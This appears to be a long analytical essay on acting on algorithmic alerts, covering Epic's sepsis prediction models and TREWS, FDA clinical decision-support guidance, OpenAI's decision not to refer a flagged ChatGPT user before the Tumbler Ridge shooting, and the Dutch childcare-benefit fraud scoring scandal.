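Epic rebuilt the model. The company reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, according to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, a more widely accepted international consensus definition of sepsis. That definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model, as the company pointed out in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, from Becker's.

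Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Such a model is harder to interpret than a weighted sum, but it has proved more accurate. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, along with a study of 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after the switch to version 2.

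Two other groups tested version 2 while hiding its scores from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues trained the model locally and tested it on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested Epic's standard version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, preprint, 2026).

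| Evaluation | Version | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 33% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2, tuned at each site | 60%, by choice of threshold | 13–26% | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 82% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, standard | 62% | 14.5% | 0.86 |

Version 2 catches far more sepsis cases than version 1, although precision has barely changed at some hospitals. The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because the 2021 study used a different definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running version 1 in the background on the same patients as version 2. When they set both versions to catch 60% of cases, version 1's precision was 7% to 14%, about half of version 2's.

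Version 2 also depends less on doctors' suspicions. At the four health systems, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis). At Mass General Brigham, the AUC held up when the cut-off was the first culture or antibiotic order, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when it was the first lactate order. Warning times varied widely, with the median alert coming about two hours before onset at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and ten hours before at Oregon Health & Science University.

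Alert thresholds also do not transfer well between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14, while Emory could set it at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases than it expected and might not find out for months.

Whether an alert counts as correct depends partly on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a precision of 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 5.9% under the CDC's surveillance definition. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to databases treat orders for cultures and antibiotics as evidence that a doctor suspected infection. If a patient has sepsis but nobody orders cultures and antibiotics, a correct alert is counted as a false alarm. When an alert prompts a doctor to order them, a doubtful case may be recorded as sepsis, which makes the model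 look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although the rate of sepsis at their four sites did not change after the switch.

Whether predictions are counted per stay or per hour matters even more for staff. Tuttle and colleagues found a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one, when they took one score per stay. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. A hospital can reasonably plan with the per-stay precision if it uses alerts to put patients on a watch list, but the hourly precision is closer to what nurses will experience if each alert sends one to the bedside to look for sepsis that is about to begin.

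### Whether the hospital's records were to blame

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames the 2021 results on Michigan's records. He writes that staff had not entered key laboratory values and vital signs in time, or had put them in fields the model could not parse. He adds that a clinician using the same records would have had the same flawed information. If he is right, a better model would have made little difference, and the hospital should have spent its money on record-keeping.

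Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site where Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on the same patients, including Michigan, so the records contained useful information that version 1 had failed to extract. Record-keeping may have improved in the roughly five years between the original study and this comparison. But doctors using Michigan's records in 2018 and 2019 still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients version 1 missed, although they could see the patients as well as the records. The faults that Singh identified, the billing codes and the definition of onset, were also choices Epic made during development.

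Santoro has a point about inputs, though. Local tuning may have helped version 2 partly by fitting it to each hospital's record-keeping habits. The model also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour with no blood count result available. Getting results faster would probably help those patients more than improving the model.

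Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, a difficulty that would remain even with perfect records.

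### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with help from nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences with TREWS, describes how the designers reduced false alarms. The software accounts for other illnesses that can resemble sepsis, and at the hospital in the study it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. Staff had asked for this delay, which improves precision but loses some warning time.

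Across 469,419 visits to five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits, and its sensitivity was 82%. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. This figure isn't directly comparable with Epic's much lower precision. The evaluations of Epic's model applied fixed criteria to the records, whereas the clinicians who confirmed a TREWS alert already knew what the software had concluded, so any automation bias would raise the 38%.

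The best-known result for TREWS comes from a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, which Adams and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to an alert within three hours than when they did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, says that acting on the alerts reduced mortality. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond early or late, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start.

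An invented example shows how such a gap could arise even if speed made no difference. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% die, while another 1,000 have a confusing mixture of illnesses and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the alerts for the obvious cases and 40% for the confusing ones. Among the 1,100 patients with a prompt response, 150 die, or 13.6%. Among the other 900, 150 also die, or 16.7%. Prompt confirmation appears to lower mortality by three percentage points, although it had no effect. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that appear in the records, but a doctor's sense that a case is puzzling may not be recorded.

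If clinicians hurry to the sickest patients, the comparison will instead understate the benefit of speed. It also covers only fast and slow responses to alerts, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how its patients would fare without alerts.

Randomised trials can answer that question, but they are few and mostly small. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a review of 36 sepsis studies from 2010 to 2021, found six, each with 142 to 1,123 patients. If about 14% of patients die without alerts, a trial would need roughly 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 3.3 percentage points.

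A trial in Thailand has since tested a machine-learning alert by randomly assigning groups of patients to the alert or to standard care. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment at that hospital, but not that it saved lives. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured anything beyond accuracy.

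Pooled results are encouraging but less certain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals had introduced alerts. For Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They warned that the hospital may have started to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die one year, and the next year doctors diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis who all survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the same number of patients die.

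### How many alerts staff can absorb

In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it, using an alert threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, but total daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

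The researchers did not measure how many of these alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of them may well have needed attention. But even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward that is short of nurses. If a hospital sets its alert threshold during a quiet month, its staff may not be able to keep up when conditions get worse.

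*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, but acknowledging an alert and evaluating one may involve different steps. A single year's figure also cannot show that attention declined, since staff may have ignored most alerts from the first day. They may even have picked out the right ones, but the health system would have to compare the patients behind the acknowledged alerts with the rest to find out.

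One remedy is to silence repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and found that an eight-hour silence after each alert would substantially reduce the total but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence and found that the AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced alerts needed closer to onset. A hospital could reduce this risk by allowing a new alert when the score rises sharply, but it would first need to test the rule on its own past scores.

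### What the FDA asks of an alert

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs are exempt under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. An exempt program must meet four criteria. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the fourth is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. The FDA regulates decision-support software outside the exemption as a medical device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). An alert that fails the fourth criterion therefore comes under FDA oversight but is not banned.

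Urgency makes the criterion harder to meet. The FDA's 2022 guidance placed time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which concerns software that supports a clinician's decisions. The 2026 guidance, which the FDA issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, moves them to the fourth. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers, the FDA reasons that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails this criterion because clinicians lack the time to review its basis. The *National Law Review* adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

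Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach has not changed, and notes that the FDA still has not said which decisions count as time-critical. This leaves the status of sepsis alerts unclear, because an hour's delay in treatment may lead to deaths, but version 2's median warning of two to ten hours leaves time to read a chart and examine a patient. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the guidance's example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which remains a regulated device. A model that predicts sepsis over a similar or shorter period would probably be regulated too.

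For exempt software, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the inputs, development data, clinical validation results and known limitations. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unusual inputs for the individual patient. A doctor could then see that an alert was based on incomplete blood results, which would be a good reason to repeat the tests. The doctor would still not know why one patient scored 40 and another scored 12.

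Being able to check a model's calculation also doesn't guarantee that its predictions are accurate. If Epic had printed version 1's weights beside every score, doctors could have confirmed the total, but the model would still have missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

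## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: an alert that was not passed to police

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had described gun violence. Staff read the conversations, and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher, injured around two dozen other people and killed herself.

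OpenAI confirmed the main steps in a letter from Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, sixteen days after the attack. Reviewers had considered referring Van Rootselaar's account to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken its rules but that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. She went on using ChatGPT through a second account, which the company's system for recognising people who return after a ban failed to detect. OpenAI discovered that account only after her name became public.

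The software raised an alert, so this was not a missed detection. OpenAI treated the alert as a breach of its rules but did not act on it as a warning about a person.

### What the reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI's April 2026 post *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company handles such alerts. Classifiers, blocklists and other software scan what users write. When they flag an account, a trained reviewer examines the conversation, its context and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of the rules or escalate the case. A small number of cases are investigated further using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police only when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

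OpenAI has not said which words triggered the June 2025 alert, and the reviewers may not have known either. About a dozen staff reviewed the conversations, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law journal article by Van Dort that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. A list of the phrases that affected the software's score would hardly have mattered, because it would only have pointed the staff back to text they had already read.

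Reviewers at Kenwood High School disagreed about what was in a picture, and looking at the bag settled the question. OpenAI's staff could agree on every word the user had typed and still disagree about whether she was planning an attack. That depended on facts outside the chats, such as whether she could get a gun and what her family, teachers or doctors had noticed.

OpenAI could not find that out, but the police might have been able to. In its later court filings, the company argued that the shooting involves local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those institutions would have held any further evidence, so a referral would have been a way to check the alert as well as a response to it. Under the rule for acting on alerts, a check is worthwhile at a much lower probability than a full response, although a police check can itself do harm.

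Alerting the police might not have prevented the attack. If officers had visited her in June 2025, they might have found a teenager who had written about violence but had done nothing they could arrest her for. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that "this could have been prevented", but nobody has published what the police knew about her or what they would have done with OpenAI's information.

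### "Credible and imminent planning"

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. This standard requires a plan for violence that is both believable and close at hand. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* misquotes the phrase as "credible or imminent planning", a much lower bar that a believable plan with no date would meet.

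The attack came more than seven months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the people who found no imminent planning in June 2025 may have been right, and the fault would lie in the standard itself. An imminence test makes sense for officers deciding whether to break down a door, but less sense for a company deciding whether to tell someone who could monitor the user. It also works badly alongside a ban, because the company then stops receiving evidence that a plan is becoming imminent, unless it recognises the user's next account.

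OpenAI had already loosened its criteria when O'Leary wrote. She said the change was made "several months ago" with help from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI may refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

If OpenAI loosened its criteria before 10 February, it had a standard under which it would have called the police, along with records of accounts it had banned under the old one. O'Leary's letter does not mention a review of those accounts. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect, and reported that OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before. Any organisation that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to recent cases that fell below the old one. This takes little work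 because staff have already gathered the evidence.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically assess the thresholds in its automated systems. Those thresholds are separate from the referral criteria and determine which conversations a person reads in the first place.

By April, OpenAI's published test was an imminent and credible "risk". O'Leary had used the word "planning" rather than "risk" when describing the 2025 decision. "Risk" is broader, but the test still includes the word "imminent", which may have decided the case. OpenAI's post mentions structured criteria for assessing risk but doesn't list them, so outsiders cannot tell how its reviewers now interpret "imminent".

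### Who made the decision

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to the German broadcaster DW. He did not say in the apology who decided against a referral or why, and the accounts conflict on both points.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting based on people familiar with the matter. According to that reporting, employees saw Van Rootselaar's descriptions as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to.

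In April 2026, families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. In September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national force. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team overruled that recommendation. That team handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, a political strategist.

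One of the September complaints alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase when a plaintiff believes something but lacks direct knowledge of it. Lehane is not a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He also denied that political or public relations factors had influenced it, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the passages NPR quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

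The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Investigators could have recommended a referral, and someone other than Lehane could have refused it. Investigators could also have found the threat credible, as the plaintiffs allege, while OpenAI found no planning that was both credible and imminent. Internal messages from June 2025 would probably resolve much of the dispute.

The remedy depends on who made the decision and why. If a public relations executive overruled trained assessors to protect the company's image, OpenAI needs to take such decisions away from people with that conflict of interest. If investigators and lawyers applied the standard honestly and found that the account did not meet it, changing who decides would achieve little, and the company was right to work on the criteria.

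The lawsuits are not close to trial. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable. Two weeks later, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the US court to dismiss the victims' cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. A ruling on that argument would decide where the cases go ahead but would not settle the facts about June 2025.

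British Columbia is itself suing OpenAI in California. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province accuses the company of designing an unsafe product and of negligence for not following its reviewers' advice. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school. It also wants the company to cover the cost of mental-health services and release the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, on the French technology site Developpez. The logs would let outsiders judge for the first time how alarming the conversations were.

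### Arguments over a lower threshold

Before the case became public, OpenAI's staff were already arguing about the threshold for referring users to the police. According to Mint, people from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 and reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. The investigators wanted to refer far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that the company typically sent to the police. The legal team argued for more user privacy, a view Altman had reportedly also expressed.

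One argument for referring more users to police is that a needless visit can frighten a family, but an unreported plan can end in a massacre. OpenAI also cannot investigate a user's life, so if it waits until the chats alone prove a plan, it will sometimes wait until the attack. A ban is a poor substitute for a referral. It removes one source of help with an attack, but the user can open another account. Harrison Dupré writes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's own customer service has encouraged users to do so after the company deactivated their accounts.

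Opponents of wider reporting answer that people treat these conversations as private. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, points out that only the user and the provider see a chatbot prompt, which makes it more like a private message than a social media post. To find dangerous users, a company has to analyse everyone else's private conversations too. OpenAI already does this, so the objection applies to its present system as well as to a lower threshold for reporting users to police. But a lower threshold would send more users' conversations to the police, which is more serious for those users than analysis within the company.

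Police checks can also be dangerous. OpenAI has cited the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced, and Van Dort notes that startled people may react in ways that lead to serious harm. The students at Kenwood had done nothing wrong and still faced armed officers. A user who has written a violent short story or is working through an old grievance may be just as harmless, but harder to clear of suspicion.

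Wider reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. OpenAI said in its April post that ChatGPT encourages distressed users to contact mental-health professionals or people they trust. Someone with violent thoughts who expects a visit from the police may stop mentioning them, and then the chatbot cannot direct that person to help and the software has nothing to flag. This is plausible but hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave no record. Wider reporting might also stop a frightened teenager from confiding in the chatbot while only making a determined attacker more careful.

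The strength of these objections depends on what police do with a referral. A low threshold for referral is easier to defend if officers telephone a parent, or ask whether there are guns in the house, than if they send an armed team. OpenAI can ask for a cautious approach and include the full conversation, but it does not control what the police do next.

Some responses do not involve the police. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. If the user is a teenager, the company plans to notify the parents, who can check a bedroom without a warrant and usually know whether a threat is out of character. However, the article also cites a Common Sense Media report that found ChatGPT's teen version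 often alerted parents late or not at all in chats about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Parental alerts also don't help when the user is an adult.

### Proposals for a duty to report

In Van Dort's view, OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not alerting police, and would have broken no American one. Canada's privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency but does not require it to. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to give the contents of customers' communications to the government. An exception allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury makes immediate disclosure necessary. This also limits how far a company could voluntarily lower its threshold for reporting, because a vague worry about what a user might do next year is hard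 to call an emergency.

Eby wants a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting because he says companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, similarly told NPR that the only people examining the safety systems are the people who profit from them. A common threshold would at least stop a company from attracting users by promising to report less than its rivals.

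Van Dort proposes a system modelled on the US law on child sexual exploitation. Under that law, a provider that learns of exploitation material must report it to a national tipline, which forwards the report to the police. Large providers face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report. For threats of violence, Van Dort suggests that providers report flagged content to a similar tipline and that outside experts decide which reports the police should see. This would take the hardest decisions away from company executives, whichever account of June 2025 is correct.

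One weakness of the comparison is that a trained person can confirm a report of an illegal image by looking at it, because the image is itself the offence. A conversation about shooting classmates may be a plan, a fantasy or a story, and the experts at the tipline would have the same chats that OpenAI's reviewers had. To do better, they would need more information, such as police or firearms records. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

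The volume could be a problem too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the child exploitation tipline between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day from one company. Threats of violence may be much rarer, but if the law required companies to send everything their software flagged, the experts would soon face the same alert fatigue as the nurses at Michigan. The child exploitation law also requires companies to report the material they find but not to search for it, so a similar law for violence could reward companies that stop looking.

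Canada's government introduced a broader law, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. It would place duties on operators of social media and chatbots and create a regulator to enforce them. Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher maximums for offences, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* says that the bill includes crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, and that the regulator would take about 18 months to set up once the bill passed. Mondaq's *Canada Moves To Regulate Online Safety* notes that much of the detail will come later, in regulations. Those regulations may determine whether a crisis protocol would have to include a call to the police.

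In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they find content suggesting a serious threat to life or safety, according to Van Dort. Someone at the company still has to decide what counts as a serious threat.

### What the published counts leave out

OpenAI has begun to publish figures, but they do not show whether its decisions are good. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the total that OpenAI announced on 30 October. At that rate, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, at least 26 times the highest figure in Mint's range for earlier years. The looser criteria probably explain part of the rise. A growing number of users or more sensitive software might also contribute, and the earlier range comes from unnamed sources who may have counted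 differently.

As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person or how many led to an arrest. It also did not say how many conversations the referrals came from. The transparency page has no count of violence flags, bans or referrals. It lists 28 "emergency requests" for the first half of 2026, but governments sent those to OpenAI. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten such requests and disclosed data in response to one.

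OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of the two news reports it cites in support is about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If those details are right, police arrested him around 20 June, so his case cannot be one of the 200 referrals from July to September.

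The case may well have been a success, but an arrest does not prove that an attack would have followed. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators could not see what he was responding to, and a message such as "Yes, that's how I'd do it" means something different after a question about a crime novel than after one about a real child.

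OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. To show whether the threshold is in the right place, the report would need to include how many accounts were flagged for violence, how many of those a person reviewed, how many OpenAI banned, how many it referred to police, and what the police found. This would still leave out users OpenAI did not refer who went on to hurt someone. Only a comparison with police records could reveal them.

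### Judging the decision in hindsight

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge the account among all the others that the software had flagged, without knowing which user, if any, would turn violent. Now that the user is known to have committed mass murder, banning the account without telling police can look like an obvious mistake. People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

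Mint describes one of the other cases, in which a teenager in Texas used ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates, and uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders also decided not to refer him to police, and employees know of no violence by him since. As described, his case looks at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's. The absence of known violence so far does not prove the decision right, because the decision about Van Rootselaar would have looked just as good until 10 February.

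Whether OpenAI should refer conversations like Van Rootselaar's to police depends heavily on how many there are, which the public information about Tumbler Ridge doesn't show. To use invented numbers, suppose that each year OpenAI's reviewers read 20 conversations as worrying as Van Rootselaar's, that one of the 20 users will carry out an attack, and that a police visit would stop one such attack in four. Referring all 20 users would prevent one attack every four years and would take 80 visits. If there were 5,000 such conversations a year and still only one attacker, preventing one attack would take 20,000 visits. Most people would accept 80 uncomfortable visits to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 20,000, some of which would go badly wrong.

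The reported objections from staff are better evidence than anything said since, because staff wanted to call the police before they knew what would happen. But the investigations team wanted many more referrals in general. If its members urged a call in most of the cases they discussed, one correct warning is little evidence of good judgement. Leaders had much more reason to listen if the team rarely urged one.

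OpenAI could test the decision more fairly by mixing the June 2025 conversations with other flagged chats from the same months, removing the names, and asking outside threat assessors which they would refer to the police. The assessors must not have seen the chats in court papers or the news. If they referred Van Rootselaar's account and few others, OpenAI made a serious error. If they also referred hundreds of accounts whose owners had harmed no one, the decision was hard, and a policy that caught her would have sent the police to all of those people too.

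The accounts that OpenAI banned for violence in earlier years without telling the police are also, in effect, an accidental silent trial, since no officer acted on the alerts. A trusted third party could compare those accounts with later criminal records and count how many of the users turned violent. The comparison would intrude on the privacy of people, most of whom had done nothing wrong, so it would need strict limits on who saw the names. It would also become harder with each year that OpenAI reports more users to the police, because when police visit a user who then does nothing, nobody can tell whether the visit prevented an attack or the alert was a false alarm.

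## Welfare fraud flags in the Netherlands and Michigan

Welfare agencies usually have more time to check an alert than schools or hospitals do. A fraud flag marks an application as wrong or dishonest, and staff can often find out whether it is wrong from contracts, bank statements and pay records. Even so, the Dutch tax authority and Michigan's unemployment agency each wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, and the errors lasted for years.

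### How the Dutch model chose applications

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% if their income is low. The state pays in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income, and reclaims any excess later, so an honest mistake can leave them with a large debt.

The Dutch tax authority's benefits division began using a risk classification model in 2013, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The division trained the model on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The model then gave every new or amended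 application a risk score between 0 and 1.

Each month, staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The division also said staff in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, so the number may have been higher in some months. An official then went through the details or asked the parents for documents. The division's director said the purpose was to catch mistakes early and spare families large repayments at the end of the year.

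The tax authority confirmed in writing that the official did not know why the model had selected a case. An official who knows only that a file is risky has to look for a fault without knowing where it might be, and may keep looking until one turns up. If the official knew that an unusual distance had raised the score, for example, they could check the address and close the file.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box, and it was one for the officials who used it, though not because it was complex. The division had scorecards listing the points for each indicator and gave eight of them to the investigators. It could have printed the relevant lines on each file.

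Those lines would have shown that Dutch citizenship was one of the indicators. On the scorecard for May 2018, one answer added eight points and the other subtracted one. The director said that not being Dutch raised the risk but was never enough by itself for a high score. In Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), a record of written questions from the lower house of parliament, the responsible minister gave two reasons for including citizenship. A criminal group had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, and foreign students risked making mistakes on applications for housing benefit, which is unrelated to childcare.

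The division dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later ruled that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million for how the division had handled applicants' nationality, according to the trade publication Computable. An official who had seen points assigned for "not Dutch" might have objected years earlier, so an explanation could have exposed a serious fault in this model.

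### Harsh law and manual searches

A high score could delay a family's payment while an official reviewed the case. Amnesty International goes further, saying that payments were suspended as soon as a family was selected. The reviewing official could label a parent a fraudster however small the mistake. The tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit if a signature was missing from the childcare contract or the parents had paid their own share late.

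Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,500 a year, of which the state pays €12,000 and the parents owe €500. If the parents pay only €400, a proportionate rule might reclaim about €100. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €12,000. Parents whom officials had labelled fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 also received the label "intent or gross negligence", without any verification, and could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families had received more, so they had more to repay. Some parents lost their homes, and others went bankrupt or divorced.

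None of this followed from the model's score. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the first parliamentary inquiry's report to the Tweede Kamer in December 2020, called the legislation rock-hard and criticised parliament and the cabinet for passing it without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules. It also found that the finance ministry's all-or-nothing approach and its use of the gross negligence label had violated the rule of law. Van Dam, the inquiry's chairman, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to choose differently.

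A second inquiry examined why the scandal could happen. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), lists wrong choices in designing, applying and amending the law first among its conclusions. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the inquiry, said that legislators had never made clear how officials should interpret article 26, the provision behind the all-or-nothing rule.

Officials also selected people without the model. A joint team set up in 2013 looked for organisers of fraud, often at childcare agencies, after tips from the police, municipal health services and other tax departments. Staff sometimes added the model's risk scores to a tip, but according to the tax authority they did not use the model to choose these cases. They also searched by nationality. Amnesty International reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation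 of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Everyone involved knew that these applicants were selected by nationality, which was discriminatory.

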